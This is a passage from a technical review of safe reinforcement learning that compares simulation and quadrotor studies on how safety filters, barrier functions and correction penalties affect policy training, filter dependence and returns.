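Masking also had lower returns than replacement, but this is weak evidence about masking in general because the benchmark's mask needs a box of safe actions with the same centre as the full action range. At $q=0.1$ the full range is −1.5 to 1.5, so the box must be centred on 0, and the largest such box is −0.2 to 0.2. If the best velocity is 0.3, the policy can't execute it. The ray mask of Stolz and colleagues doesn't have this restriction.

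Krasowski and colleagues then compared the four ways to record a filtered step. For both replacement and projection, storing the proposed action with a penalty gave the highest return and the fewest interventions. Its average return was also higher than that of the unfiltered learners. Without the penalty, projection did much worse than replacement. Storing the executed action, or both actions, seemed to help with projection but lowered returns with replacement.

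The result for recording the executed action is hard to interpret because it averages over PPO and off-policy algorithms. Recording the executed action biases PPO, but off-policy algorithms can use it if their targets are filtered. The penalty result is more informative because the proposed action with a penalty is a consistent record for all five algorithms.

### Moving the filter from the environment into the policy

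Markgraf and colleagues used projection throughout and changed only whether the filter belonged to the environment or to the policy. They trained TD3 and A2C on four tasks:

- **Pendulum.** The policy balances a pendulum with two state variables and one action.
- **Quadrotor.** The policy controls two thrusts to hover at a fixed point, with six state variables and random disturbances.
- **Navigation.** A point robot accelerates toward a goal past three randomly placed obstacles, at least one of which is always between the start and the goal.
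- **Energy management.** The policy sets the power of a battery and a heat pump in a building. It tries to keep the indoor temperature near a set point at low cost, and the filter keeps that temperature between 18 and 24 degrees.

The best action is often well inside the safe set in the two balancing tasks, and usually on the boundary in navigation. In energy management it can be in either place, depending on whether comfort or cost matters more at the time.

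For each setting, they trained seven policies and evaluated each on ten random seeds. The table below gives the average returns for TD3, with the average number of corrections per episode in parentheses. Less negative returns are better. For each remedy, the table gives results for the weight with the best return among the four they tried (0.1, 0.5, 1 and 2).

| Task | In environment, no remedy | In environment, reward penalty | In policy, no remedy | In policy, distance loss | In policy, penalty critic |
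|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 (0.01) | −13.2 (0.03) | −10.5 (4.1) | −8.1 (1.3) | −7.5 (16.5) |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 (194) | −42.8 (46) | −66.3 (200) | −49.3 (193) | −44.3 (135) |
| Navigation | −34.2 (84) | −32.7 (80) | −51.3 (82) | −26.1 (44) | −31.0 (43) |
| Energy | −16.1 (17) | −18.7 (3) | −26.5 (23) | −13.6 (16) | −12.6 (12) |

Without a remedy, TD3 did clearly better in three of the four tasks when the filter was in the environment rather than in the policy. The difference was small in the fourth task, the pendulum. In the other three, several training runs with the filter in the policy never converged, a problem Markgraf and colleagues did not see with the filter in the environment.

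These tests count against the claim that a learner goes wrong because it doesn't know about its filter. The TD3 learner with no information about the filter trained reliably, while the one that received the filter's exact derivative sometimes failed. Markgraf and colleagues attribute the failures to the zero-gradient problem, which an imperfect critic can soften when the filter is in the environment but not when the learner uses the filter's exact derivative. But they didn't measure the critic's slope during these training runs, so the evidence for this explanation is indirect.

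The remedies provide stronger indirect evidence. Both the distance loss and the penalty critic give the actor a gradient that bypasses the filter, and both fixed the convergence problems. The distance loss did best in navigation, while the penalty critic did better than the distance loss in the other tasks. This fits the theory that a distance loss stops at the boundary. On the pendulum, though, the difference between the two remedies was small compared with the standard deviation across evaluations, which was about 6.

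Markgraf and colleagues concluded from statistical tests that at least one of the two remedies always matched or beat TD3 with a reward penalty in the environment. Differentiating the filter caused the smallest slowdown in navigation, about 3.6 times, and the slowdown reached 12 times on the quadrotor and in energy management. The reward penalty took no extra time.

TD3 trained reliably but still depended on its filter. With the filter in the environment and no penalty, the quadrotor policy needed 194 corrections per episode, and episodes appear to have been 200 steps long. The policy had converged on proposing actions outside the safe set at almost every step. A penalty weight of 2 reduced the corrections to 46 per episode and improved the return from −49.4 to −42.8. Markgraf and colleagues didn't run the policies without the filter, so the number of corrections is only a rough measure of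 dependence. Still, a policy that needs correction at nearly every step is unlikely to fly safely without the filter.

### How A2C failed on the pendulum

In theory, moving the filter makes no difference for A2C, and the results are consistent with this. Without a remedy, both placements gave the same average returns and correction counts to two decimal places in all four tasks. The reward penalty and the penalty critic also gave the same figures as each other in three tasks. In energy management, however, the reward penalty at weight 1 left 4.7 corrections per episode and the penalty critic left none, with similar returns. This difference may come from the second network, because two critics trained separately make different errors from one critic trained on the combined reward.

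A2C also gave the clearest case of training failing when the learner was not told about the filter. On the pendulum, its policy ended with an average return of −177 and 170 corrections per episode. TD3, which had the same filter in its environment and was told no more about it, reached −11.5 and needed almost no corrections.

Markgraf and colleagues don't report returns for unfiltered A2C, so the failure could in principle have another cause. Two facts suggest the filter caused it. They tuned A2C's settings without a filter, so A2C could presumably balance the pendulum without one. And adding the distance loss raised the average return to between −8.0 and −7.1 at every weight. Aliasing would explain both the failure and the recovery if nearly all of A2C's proposals were unsafe.

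A reward penalty was a much less dependable remedy:

| Penalty weight | Pendulum, TD3 | Pendulum, A2C | Navigation, TD3 | Navigation, A2C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −11.5 | −177.1 | −34.2 | −19.5 |
| 0.1 | −13.2 | −32.9 | −34.2 | −22.0 |
| 0.5 | −29.3 | −24.6 | −32.7 | −41.3 |
| 1 | −23.3 | −114.2 | −39.1 | −50.2 |
| 2 | −45.5 | −156.4 | −48.1 | −56.1 |

A2C on the pendulum gained most of the improvement at a weight of 0.5 and lost nearly all of it at a weight of 2. Results at 0.5 were still uneven, with a standard deviation of 41 around an average return of −24.6. Since the return can't be above zero, some evaluations must have gone very badly. With the distance loss, the standard deviation never exceeded about 7.

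The size of the penalty relative to the task reward may explain the trouble. The pendulum's action ranges from −8 to 8, so a correction of 4 is not extreme. If the penalty uses the same units, this correction incurs a penalty of 32 at weight 2. Leaning by 0.5 radians for one step reduces the task reward by only about 0.25, so the penalty is more than a hundred times larger.

With a penalty weight of 2, the filter made no corrections to TD3's actions on the pendulum, yet the return was −45.5. The penalty can't account for the lower return, because without corrections there was no penalty. The policy had learned to control the pendulum less well, perhaps by avoiding any state or action where the filter might intervene.

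These results qualify two findings of the earlier benchmark by Krasowski and colleagues, that a penalty gave the best average return and that fewer interventions often went with higher returns. Markgraf and colleagues confirm that a penalty can help, most clearly on the quadrotor, where it improved the return of both algorithms. But with TD3 on the pendulum and in energy management, every penalty weight they tried lowered the average return. In energy management, a weight of 1 eliminated the corrections but lowered the return from −16.1 to −23.1. A low intervention count can therefore mean either that the policy has learned to do the task safely or that it has become too cautious to do it well.

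The newer results also show that averaging over algorithms can be misleading. An unpenalised projection was nearly harmless to TD3 on the pendulum but disastrous for A2C, so the average would suggest a moderate problem that neither algorithm had.

### Filtered and unfiltered training side by side

Oh and colleagues trained the same algorithm with and without a filter to control a small car with two driven wheels in Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot tasks. In the Goal task, the car has to reach a fixed goal without hitting any of four pillars or crossing a square wall. In the Circle task, it earns reward for driving fast along a circle inside a square wall.

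They had no equations for the car's dynamics, so they learned the filter too. They first trained a safety policy for two million steps to keep the car away from walls and pillars, along with a network that estimates how small the safety margin will become. They then built two filters from these:

- The value-based filter executes the proposed action if the network rates it safe, and otherwise hands control to the safety policy.
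- The rollout-based filter simulates the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the safety policy. If the car comes almost to a stop without a collision, the filter allows the action. Otherwise, the safety policy takes over.

The value-based filter can make mistakes because its network is only approximate. The rollout-based filter checks each action in the simulator. Because a stopped car stays safe in these tasks, this check can guarantee safety even though the safety policy is learned.

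The learner was SAC without a correction penalty, and a diagram in the published paper by Oh and colleagues shows that it stored the proposed action. The test is therefore a clean example of naive composition during training. The baselines were ordinary SAC, with each episode ending at the first violation, and constrained policy optimization (CPO), which tries to keep the expected number of violations within a budget. Each method was run with five random seeds.

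| | Goal | Circle |
|---|---|---|
| Values in each observation | 72 | 40 |
| Training steps | 100,000 | 150,000 |
| Violations with rollout-based filter | 0 | 0 |
| Violations with value-based filter | Some, but fewer than either baseline | Some, but fewer than either baseline |
| Most violations | CPO | Ordinary SAC |
| Final return with rollout-based filter | About the same as ordinary SAC | Clearly higher than ordinary SAC |
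| Final return with value-based filter | About the same as ordinary SAC | About the same as ordinary SAC |

Oh and colleagues published the returns as learning curves, without exact figures. The curves for both filters levelled off within the training budget and varied little between seeds. CPO learned much more slowly and had a far lower return at the end of the budget. With more training, CPO caught up in the Goal task, but in the Circle task it stayed below SAC with the rollout-based filter.

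In the Circle task, SAC also learned substantially faster with the rollout-based filter than without one. Oh and colleagues suggest that this is because high speeds near the wall make crashes likely, and the filter keeps the learner from collecting a lot of useless data. The filter made less difference to learning speed in the Goal task, where many routes avoid the obstacles.

These results are direct evidence that an unknown filter does not always destabilise training, but they don't show that filtering reduces the total training needed. The comparison leaves out the two million steps used to train the safety policy. That is 20 times the number of training steps for the Goal task and 13 times the number for the Circle task, though using the same filter for many tasks would spread those steps across them. The zero violations also cover only the training of the task policy.

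The comparison of returns also calls for caution, for two reasons. Ordinary SAC lost all further reward in an episode after a crash, while a filtered learner could carry on, so part of the filter's advantage may come from longer episodes. Oh and colleagues also tried several safety thresholds for the value-based filter and kept the one with the highest return and fewest violations in each task. The rollout-based filter gave stronger results without this selection.

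The safety policy differs most from a barrier filter in how it replaces unsafe actions. A barrier filter picks a safe action close to the proposed one, whereas the safety policy tends to slow the car down or turn it on the spot, which lowers the reward in a task that rewards speed. As with random replacement, this gives the learned policy an incentive to stop proposing unsafe actions, even though the reward contains no explicit penalty. A barrier filter's smaller corrections may lower the reward only slightly or not at all.

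### What carries over to a barrier filter

The projection experiments are the most similar to using a barrier filter, because a barrier filter also executes the nearest allowed action. TD3's trouble with a filter in the policy and A2C's failure on the pendulum could therefore both occur with a barrier filter.

How often they would occur is less clear, because the filters start acting at different times. A filter based on an invariant set corrects an action only when the next state might be outside the set, which corresponds to $\alpha=10$ in the wall example. With $\alpha=2$, the filter starts correcting a proposed action of −1.5 five times as far from the wall, so aliasing affects a larger share of the states. None of these experiments varies how early the filter starts acting.

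The simulations also leave out some of the harder problems with barrier filters. A safe action always exists in an invariant set, so the filter's constraints always have a solution. Markgraf and colleagues and Krasowski and colleagues computed their safe sets from known dynamics and bounded disturbances, and all three groups kept the filter fixed while the task policy trained. The simulations therefore did not test a barrier filter that learns its model during training.

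All the tasks are small. The systems studied by Markgraf and colleagues and by Krasowski and colleagues have at most six physical state variables and two actions. The car studied by Oh and colleagues has many more sensor readings but only two actions, and the walls and pillars around it never move. With more action dimensions, a single constraint removes a smaller share of the learning signal, but a robot with many joints may have many constraints active at once. The experiments can't show which effect would be stronger.

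The choice of settings also affects how much of the poor learning can be attributed to the filter. Markgraf and colleagues tuned each algorithm without a filter and kept those settings for all the filtered versions. This fairly tests what happens when an engineer adds a filter to a learner that already works. But a filter changes the size of the gradients, so A2C might have balanced the pendulum with a different learning rate and no remedy. Comparing the best of four penalty weights with a single unmodified version also favours the remedies. Even if all four weights performed the same as the unmodified version, noise would make the best one look about one standard error better.

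These simulations therefore give little evidence that an unknown filter destabilises training. Markgraf and colleagues tested eight combinations of algorithm and task with the filter in the environment, and only A2C on the pendulum failed outright. Projection without a penalty also did poorly on average in the benchmark of Krasowski and colleagues. Neither study reports a critic whose estimates grew without limit. Policies more often stopped improving too early or kept relying on the filter's corrections, and it often helped to tell the learner how large those corrections were.

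These tests had too few runs to rule out rarer failures. If five independent runs all converge, the true failure rate could still be as high as 45% at 95% confidence, or 35% with seven runs. Markgraf and colleagues also use the interquartile mean in their main charts, which drops the lowest and highest quarter of the results. One failed run out of seven would hardly change that mean, although it would lower the ordinary averages quoted here.

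## Simulation tests of remedies built for barrier filters

The studies by Krasowski, Markgraf, Oh and their colleagues do not show how a learner behaves with an actual barrier filter. Four other simulation studies use one, and each tests a remedy for the mismatch between proposed and executed actions. Only two of the four also train an unmodified learner with the same filter, so it is hard to tell whether the remedy was needed in the other two.

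### Adding past corrections to the policy

Cheng, Orosz and colleagues (2019) gave an early statement of the problem in *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Continuous Control Tasks*. They point out that the algorithm updates one policy while a different one controls the machine. In their example, a car's policy outputs an action that would drive the car into an obstacle, and the filter steers the car around it. The next update should start from what the car did, but an ordinary algorithm starts from the policy's unsafe action.

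Their remedy is to make the filter's past corrections part of the policy. Let $u_k(x)$ be the output of the trained network after $k$ updates, and let $b_j(x)$ be the correction that the filter makes in state $x$ after $j$ updates. The executed action is

$$u_{\text{exec}}=u_k(x)+\sum_{j=0}^{k-1}b_j(x)+b_k(x).$$

The first two terms together are now the proposed action, and the filter adds only the last one.

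In the wall example at $q=0.1$ with $\alpha=2$, suppose the network outputs −1.5 and the filter adds 1.3. If the network still outputs −1.5 after the next update, the stored correction turns this into a proposal of −0.2, which the filter passes. If the update moves the output to −1.4, the vehicle executes −0.1, whereas with an ordinary filter it would still execute −0.2. The stored correction also helps exploration, because with a standard deviation of 0.5, about half the proposals are safe, compared with 0.5% without it.

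Computing the sum of earlier corrections exactly would mean keeping every earlier network and solving a quadratic program for each one, so Cheng and colleagues train a second network to predict it. Prediction errors don't affect safety, because the filter still checks the total. With the exact sum and TRPO as the learning algorithm, the new proposed policy's return can fall below the last deployed policy's by only a bounded amount, but this bound may not hold when the sum is approximated. The bound also leaves out the newest correction, which Cheng and colleagues expect to shrink quickly to zero.

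In one of the method's two test tasks, the policy had to balance a pendulum within 1 radian of upright, and the filter's initial model overstated the pendulum's mass and length by 40%. With the filter and the stored corrections, TRPO and deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), an off-policy algorithm with a deterministic actor, both came close to the best possible return very quickly and never left the safe range. Without a filter, both algorithms violated the limit badly and only sometimes found an equally good controller. In a representative filtered run, the first policy left the pendulum resting near the edge of the safe range, while the last policy brought it upright without any corrections.

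In the other task, the policy controlled the fourth of five cars in a line and had to save fuel while the filter kept it at least 2 metres from its neighbours. TRPO learned faster and usually did better with the method than without it. DDPG never found a good controller, but it did even worse without a filter, so the filter probably wasn't the main cause of its failure. The filtered runs had no safety violations, whereas almost every unfiltered run had collisions, even late in training.

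These tests include a barrier filter that changes while the policy trains, which the earlier simulations lacked. Cheng and colleagues refit a Gaussian process model of the dynamics after each policy update, using only the latest 1,000 or so records. Refitting in principle makes the filtered environment non-stationary, but both algorithms still converged on the pendulum.

The tests don't show that the stored corrections helped, because Cheng and colleagues never ran the filter without them. The whole improvement could come from the filter. On the pendulum, for example, the filter keeps the learner out of states in which the pendulum has already fallen, so the learner collects its data in the states that matter for balancing.

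### Sending gradients through the filter

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Robust Control Barrier Functions*, Emam, Notomista and colleagues (2021) ran the missing comparison and added their own remedy. They also argue that learning is difficult if the updates use only the proposed action, because the filter's output changes sharply near unsafe states.

They also object to the method of Cheng and colleagues, for two reasons. A network that predicts past corrections badly could mislead the learner. And the discrete-time barrier condition gives a quadratic program only if $h$ is linear in the state, so obstacles must have flat sides.

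Their alternative is to make the filter a differentiable layer and train SAC on executed actions throughout. The critic learns $Q(x,u_{\text{exec}})$ from the target

$$r+\gamma\big[Q(x',\phi(x',u'))-\alpha_e\log\pi(u'\mid x')\big],$$

where $u'$ is the next proposed action, $\phi(x',u')$ is what the filter would execute, and the logarithm is SAC's randomness bonus with weight $\alpha_e$. The actor maximises $Q(x,\phi(x,u))-\alpha_e\log\pi(u\mid x)$. Filtering the action in both formulas keeps the critic and the actor consistent. The extra quadratic programs slow down training but not deployment.

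The filter is robust, meaning it enforces the barrier condition for every disturbance in a range that a Gaussian process estimates and updates during training.

Emam and colleagues compared four learners, each with ten random seeds. Two used the differentiable layer, and one of these also trained on synthetic data from the learned model. The other two were baselines with an ordinary filter. One used the filter alone, which is naive composition with a real barrier filter, and the other added a network that predicts corrections, as in Cheng and colleagues' method. None of the learners violated the constraints.

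The results depended heavily on the task. In the easier task, where a wheeled robot had to reach a goal without hitting round obstacles, all four learners converged to an optimal policy. The synthetic data sped up learning, but the differentiable layer on its own was only slightly better than the baselines. Emam and colleagues attribute the layer's small advantage to the round obstacles, which make the filter's output change smoothly.

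In the harder task, the learner again controlled the fourth car in a line of five. The reward was the negative square of the car's acceleration, and the filter kept the car at least 3.5 units from the cars on either side. The lead car sped up and slowed down repeatedly to imitate traffic, so the filter sometimes had to make the fourth car brake or accelerate hard. Both learners with the differentiable layer needed much less data than the baselines, and in several runs the baseline with the filter alone never learned a useful policy.

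Those failed runs are the strongest evidence in these studies that an unknown barrier filter can disrupt training. The contrast with the wheeled robot is also consistent with sharp corrections being the cause. However, the two tasks differ in many other ways, and Emam and colleagues didn't vary the sharpness of the corrections within one task. They also don't report results for SAC without a filter on the car task, so it's unclear how often SAC fails there on its own.

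A changing filter could also have contributed, because it can make old records of proposed actions wrong without affecting records of executed actions. If the baselines' filter was updating in the same way, the differentiable method had an advantage unrelated to sharp corrections or gradients.

It is also unclear how much the gradient through the filter helped. The car has only one action, its acceleration, so when a constraint is active, the filter's derivative is almost zero (not exactly zero, because the filter can relax the constraint for a large penalty). The actor therefore gets almost no gradient from the critic for any proposal that the filter corrects. The improvement probably came mostly from the critic, which no longer had to learn where the filter starts to act. Training the critic on executed actions without differentiating the filter would have tested this.

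The car result seems to conflict with Markgraf and colleagues' experiments, in which TD3 did worse in three of four tasks after they moved the filter into the policy. The choice of algorithm may explain the difference. TD3's actor outputs a single action, and the gradient can vanish completely if that action is unsafe. SAC's actor samples its actions, so even if the average action is unsafe, some samples may be safe and carry a gradient. The randomness bonus also widens the distribution without going through the filter. Neither study compares the two algorithms directly.

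### Adding a barrier reward

Emam and colleagues assume that the filter stays on after training, whereas Yang and colleagues want to remove it, eventually from a humanoid robot. *CBF-RL* therefore combines a filter during training with a reward that teaches the policy to propose safe actions itself.

In the navigation study, a vehicle had to cross a square area to a goal without hitting obstacles or walls, and its start, goal and obstacles were in random positions. The barrier $h$ was the distance to the nearest obstacle or wall, so at any moment the filter had a single constraint and could use the closed formula. The extra reward was

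$$r_{\text{cbf}}=100\left[\min\big(\nabla h^\top u_{\text{prop}}+\alpha h,\ 0\big)+\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|u_{\text{prop}}-u_{\text{exec}}\|^2}{0.5^2}\right)-1\right].$$

The first part measures by how much the proposed velocity violates the barrier condition. Since $h$ is a distance, this part equals minus the size of the correction. The exponential part also becomes more negative as the correction grows, but it levels off at −1. Both parts are zero when the filter leaves the velocity unchanged.

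At $q=0.1$ with $\alpha=2$, a proposal of −1.5 would lower the reward by about 230, and a proposal of −0.3 would lower it by about 14. The reward therefore differs between proposals that the filter maps to the same executed action. Unlike a squared penalty, the first part has a constant slope up to the boundary.

This reward is large compared with the others in the task. Moving straight toward the goal at full speed earns 20 per step, and a correction of only 0.13 brings a penalty of about the same size. The penalty for hitting an obstacle is 1, although a crash presumably also ends the episode, so the policy loses any later reward.

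Yang and colleagues trained four policies with PPO, in 4,096 parallel environments for 1,500 steps. They used the filter and the barrier reward together, each on its own, or neither. They then measured how often each policy reached the goal in 1,000 random test environments:

| Training | Success with the filter on | Success with the filter off |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and barrier reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |
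| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Barrier reward only | Not tested | 91.9% |
| Neither | Not tested | 51.4% |

The policy trained with only the filter is another case of naive composition. Its learning curve rose about as fast as with the barrier reward added, so the drop of 60 percentage points when the filter was removed shows that the policy depended on the filter, not that it failed to converge. It unsurprisingly did worse than the ordinary policy, since it had never crashed during training and had no incentive to propose actions that avoid obstacles.

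The barrier reward cut the drop from 60 points to about 6. With the filter on, it made no measurable difference, as 99.0% and 98.8% differ by two tests in a thousand. These results give an engineer who plans to keep the filter no reason to add the reward.

The results also leave some doubt about whether training with the filter improves a policy that will later run without it. In tests without a filter, the policy trained with both the filter and the barrier reward succeeded 92.7% of the time, compared with 91.9% for the policy trained with the barrier reward alone. With 1,000 tests each, chance can easily produce a gap of that size. The filter's benefits were clearer during training, when it prevented collisions and sped up learning.

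The gap was larger when Yang and colleagues added random disturbances to the vehicle's velocity, with a standard deviation of 20% of its top speed. Without a filter at test time, the combined policy then succeeded in 91.7% of tests and the reward-only policy in 87.6%. Random variation between test environments is unlikely to explain this four-point gap, but variation between training runs could, and they don't report results for separate training seeds.

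The ordinary policy's 51.4% is a weak baseline because its collision penalty was so small. A larger penalty might have produced a much better policy without a filter or a barrier reward. This doesn't affect the finding about filter dependence, which comes from comparing the same policy with the filter on and off.

### Adding the filter only at deployment

The navigation study does not test the ordinary policy with a filter at deployment. This is the other form of naive composition, and the obvious baseline for anyone who can keep a filter on the machine. A policy that drives straight at its goal may crash often, but a barrier filter would steer it around many of the obstacles. Training with the filter would have given no advantage in final performance if the ordinary policy had reached 99% with a filter, but a very large one if it had stayed near 51%.

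Emam and colleagues have some evidence on this from a different experiment. They wanted to know whether a policy that trained with one set of obstacles could cope with another. They tested each policy in 200 new layouts, with a filter adapted to the new obstacles. One of the policies had trained in an empty environment without a filter, and so met both obstacles and filter for the first time in the test. The experiment used the wheeled robot and a simulated drone that moves in a vertical plane:

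| Training | Wheeled robot, goals reached | Drone, goals reached |
|---|---|---|
| No obstacles, no filter | 81% | 87% |
| Ordinary filter | 21% | 34% |
| Differentiable filter | 17% | 52% |
| Differentiable filter, with next action unfiltered in the critic's target | 63% | 69% |

The policy trained without a filter did best in both cases. Adding a barrier filter at deployment can therefore work fairly well, at least for a policy that has already learned to reach the goal. This policy still missed the goal in 13% to 19% of layouts, and Emam and colleagues don't say why. One plausible reason is that it had learned nothing about obstacles and sometimes got stuck against one, as the control theory of filtered systems would predict.

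The comparison puts the other policies at a disadvantage, because they had trained with obstacles in different places. Emam and colleagues plotted the value function that the wheeled robot learned with the differentiable filter and found low values around the old obstacles, so the robot was avoiding places that were now free. This is also a form of filter dependence, but the policy depends on the filter's particular constraints rather than on whether the filter is switched on. Differentiating the filter did not solve the problem, since it improved the drone's result but slightly lowered the robot's.

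The policies in the last row trained with the filter on, but their critics' targets were computed as if it would switch off after the current step. In the wall example, the same kind of target made the critic's estimates far too high. Emam and colleagues chose it so that the critic would estimate the value of reaching the goal as if there were no obstacles. The resulting value function closely matched the one from the empty environment. Extrapolation may be less dangerous in this task because the critic's training data include the robot driving in every direction elsewhere on the map.

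These results don't replace the missing test, because they concern a change of obstacles, whereas Yang and colleagues varied the obstacles throughout training. Emam and colleagues also trained with SAC rather than PPO, and on different machines.

### Training the critic on executed actions

Kushwaha and Biron also train SAC's critic on executed actions, with a filtered next action in the target, but they don't differentiate the filter. Their actor maximises the critic's value at the proposed action, minus a penalty for breaking the barrier condition:

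$$Q(x,u_{\text{prop}})-\lambda_h\big[\max\big(0,\ b(x)-a^\top u_{\text{prop}}\big)\big]^2 .$$

The filter's constraint is $a^\top u\ge b(x)$, and the formula omits SAC's entropy bonus. Because the critic is trained only on executed actions, its gradient can be misleading, and the penalty must be strong enough to keep that gradient from pushing the actor's actions out of the safe set.

The penalty may be too weak to offset the critic's pull, because it uses the predicted shortfall in $h$ at the next step, which can be much smaller than the correction. In the wall example, a proposal of −1.5 needs a correction of 1.3 but causes a shortfall of only 0.13. With $\lambda_h=1$, the value that Kushwaha and Biron use, the penalty pushes the proposal back with a slope of 0.026. The straight-line critic from the earlier example pulls it toward the wall with a slope of 1, which is about 40 times as strong.

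The penalty is even weaker in Kushwaha and Biron's simulated quadrotor if the code follows the published formula. Thrust changes vertical speed before it changes height, so the action had almost no immediate effect on a barrier based on height alone. They replaced that barrier with a weighted sum of height and vertical speed, which made the action's effect on the barrier 40 times as large. That effect is still only 0.0022 per unit of action, so the slope of the penalty is about 0.00001 times the size of the correction. A fairly small error in a neural critic could outweigh that slope.

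The experiments cover six tasks, with three random seeds each. The cart-pole tasks limit the position of a cart that balances a pole, and the two walking robots have a speed limit. The violation rate is the share of steps outside the safe set:

| Task | Return, filtered SAC | Return, ordinary SAC | Violations, filtered SAC | Violations, ordinary SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole, balancing | 88.6 | 88.5 | 0% | 23.0% |
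| Cart-pole, tracking | 97.0 | 95.6 | 0% | 35.0% |
| Quadrotor, hovering | 195.5 | 196.0 | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| Quadrotor, tracking | 170.6 | 195.8 | 0.4% | 12.5% |
| Walker | 2,607 | 3,803 | 37.0% | 77.8% |
| HalfCheetah | 2,290 | 7,741 | 82.8% | 97.9% |

The cart-pole results are weak evidence for the remedy. The filter appears to remove all violations without reducing return. By the end of training on the tracking task, it was correcting only about 0.02% of actions, which Kushwaha and Biron take as a sign that the actor had learned the constraint. But their figures are inconsistent. They state limits of 0.2 metres on either side of the centre, so the smaller of the two barrier values can never exceed 0.2, yet they report a minimum barrier value of about 1.94 for balancing. Unless they rescaled the barrier, the filter was enforcing much wider limits than the stated ones and would have had very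 little to correct. The average cost in the balancing task was also the same with and without the filter, at 9.6.

On the quadrotor tracking task, the filter greatly reduced violations, but the return varied widely between runs. SAC with a plain reward penalty for violations kept them almost as low, at 0.7%, and had a higher return of 192.7.

The walking robots were the hardest case for the filter. Their speed changes abruptly when they hit the ground, which the linear Koopman model predicts poorly. The safety margin for prediction error was about 0.001 on the cart-pole and quadrotor, but 0.70 on Walker and 1.78 on HalfCheetah. Kushwaha and Biron say that the barrier condition can become trivial once a robot is well over the speed limit, so the filter stops acting. Their inequality suggests instead that the condition can become too strict to meet. With $\eta=0.9$ and a margin of 0.70, a Walker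 at $h=-5$ has to reach at least $0.1\times(-5)+0.70=0.2$ in one step, which is probably impossible, so the filter has to relax the constraint. If an action can change the speed only slightly in one step, the filter may then leave the policy's proposed action almost unchanged.

The HalfCheetah agent lost 70% of its return and still broke the speed limit in most steps. Kushwaha and Biron blame the actor's penalty, which continued to discourage speed even when the filter was making hardly any corrections. If they are right, the remedy reduced performance more than the filter did in this test.

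Their only ablation varies the barrier constant $\eta$ on Walker. A lower value makes the filter brake earlier as the robot approaches the speed limit. At the default of 0.9, the return was 2,607. At 0.7, the filter overrode the actor in 85% of steps and the robot never learned to walk properly, with an average return of about 26. At 0.5, the constraint was so often impossible to satisfy that the filter intervened in only 6% of steps. The return was 3,405, with violations in 84.5% of steps.

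The collapse at 0.7 shows that a learner with consistent records and a penalty can still fail under a strict barrier filter, although the results at 0.7 and 0.5 each come from a single run. A short trial would not have revealed the problem. After 150,000 steps, all three settings looked safe because the robot hadn't yet learned to move fast enough for the speed limit to matter.

The ablation doesn't isolate either of the method's two changes to SAC, because all three runs train the critic on executed actions and include the actor's penalty. The baselines can't separate the changes either, because none of them has a filter. Separating them would take at least two more versions with the same filter, one that stores proposed actions and one that sets the penalty weight to zero. A third version, ordinary SAC with the filter and neither change, would show whether either change was needed.

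## Tests on physical robots

A real robot differs from its simulator in mass, friction, delays and sensor noise, which also makes the filter's model less accurate. Hardware tests can show whether a filter still prevents violations despite this model error, and whether the filter and policy together make the robot chatter. They are much weaker evidence about whether a filter disrupts learning, because engineers usually train the policy in simulation and copy the finished network to the robot, where its weights no longer change. A policy whose training diverged would rarely be tested on a robot. Most of the evidence about training in hardware studies therefore comes from their simulations.

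### Training a quadrotor with a predictive filter

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues trained policies with and without a filter and flew them on a Crazyflie 2.0, a small quadrotor. Their filter is predictive and doesn't use a CBF. At each time step, it searches for a sequence of future actions that starts as close as possible to the proposed action, respects all the limits, and brings the drone to a state where a known backup controller can keep it safe. The drone then executes the first action. This method requires no function $h$, but it usually takes more computation than a barrier filter. Both kinds of filter change an unsafe action as little as possible, so action aliasing can affect both.

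They tested three changes to PPO's training, separately and in every combination:

- **Filtering actions.** The filter is on during training, and the learner stores the proposed action.
- **Penalising corrections.** The reward falls with the squared size of the correction.
- **Safe resets.** Before each episode, the program draws a random starting state and checks whether the filter can find a safe sequence from it. If not, it draws another.

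In simulation, the drone had to fly a figure eight in five seconds. The path went slightly outside the position limits, so no policy could follow it exactly and stay within them. The drone earned a reward of up to 1 at each of the 250 steps, depending on how close it was to the path. The team trained each version with five random seeds and tested it from 100 safe starting states.

Using all three changes gave the highest return, the fastest convergence and the fewest violations during training. Filtering the actions almost eliminated violations. The correction penalty made the inputs smoother and, at a suitable weight, raised the return. Safe resets greatly improved convergence, although they change only where episodes start, not how the learner handles corrections. So some of the advantage over ordinary training is unrelated to the mismatch between proposed and executed actions. Pizarro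 Bejarano and colleagues also tested naive composition, which filters actions without the other two changes, and don't report that it diverged.

They then compared the full method with ordinary training at several penalty weights. The ordinary learner had no filter, so its penalty was a fixed deduction for each violation. In the table, a higher input rate of change means jerkier control, measured with the filter on:

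| Training | Return with filter | Return without filter | Input rate of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 | 16.4 |
| Ordinary, violation penalty 0.1 | 210.3 | 222.2 | 4.7 |
| Ordinary, violation penalty 1 | 199.1 | 206.8 | 3.2 |
| Full method, correction weight 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 | 9.4 |
| Full method, correction weight 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 | 7.5 |
| Full method, correction weight 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 | 3.8 |
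| Full method, correction weight 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 | 3.0 |

The ordinary policies were trained without the filter, which was added only at deployment. Adding it reduced the return of the policy trained without a violation penalty by about 22 points. Some of that loss was unavoidable, because part of the policy's unfiltered return came from flying outside the limits. The full method recovered about 14 points, but an ordinary policy trained with a small violation penalty recovered 10 of them, so penalizing violations during training was enough to get most of the gain. The remaining gap of 4 points is small compared with the standard deviations of about 14, which combine differences between starting states and between training seeds.

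The table also shows severe filter dependence. At a correction weight of 1, the policy had the best return with the filter on but lost 85% of it with the filter off. At a weight of 10, the average return didn't drop when the filter was off, and the return with the filter on was only 3 points lower than at a weight of 1. Every policy still broke some constraints without the filter, so a good unfiltered return didn't mean that the policy was safe.

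Policies trained with filtered actions and safe resets reached 80% of their final return in a tenth of the steps that ordinary training took, and passed a return of 200 in 40% as many steps. However, each step took about five times as long to compute, so reaching 200 would have taken about twice as much computing time. Needing fewer steps helps more when experience is harder to collect. In the more detailed simulator that the team used to prepare for real flights, the filter lengthened each step only from about 14 to 16 milliseconds.

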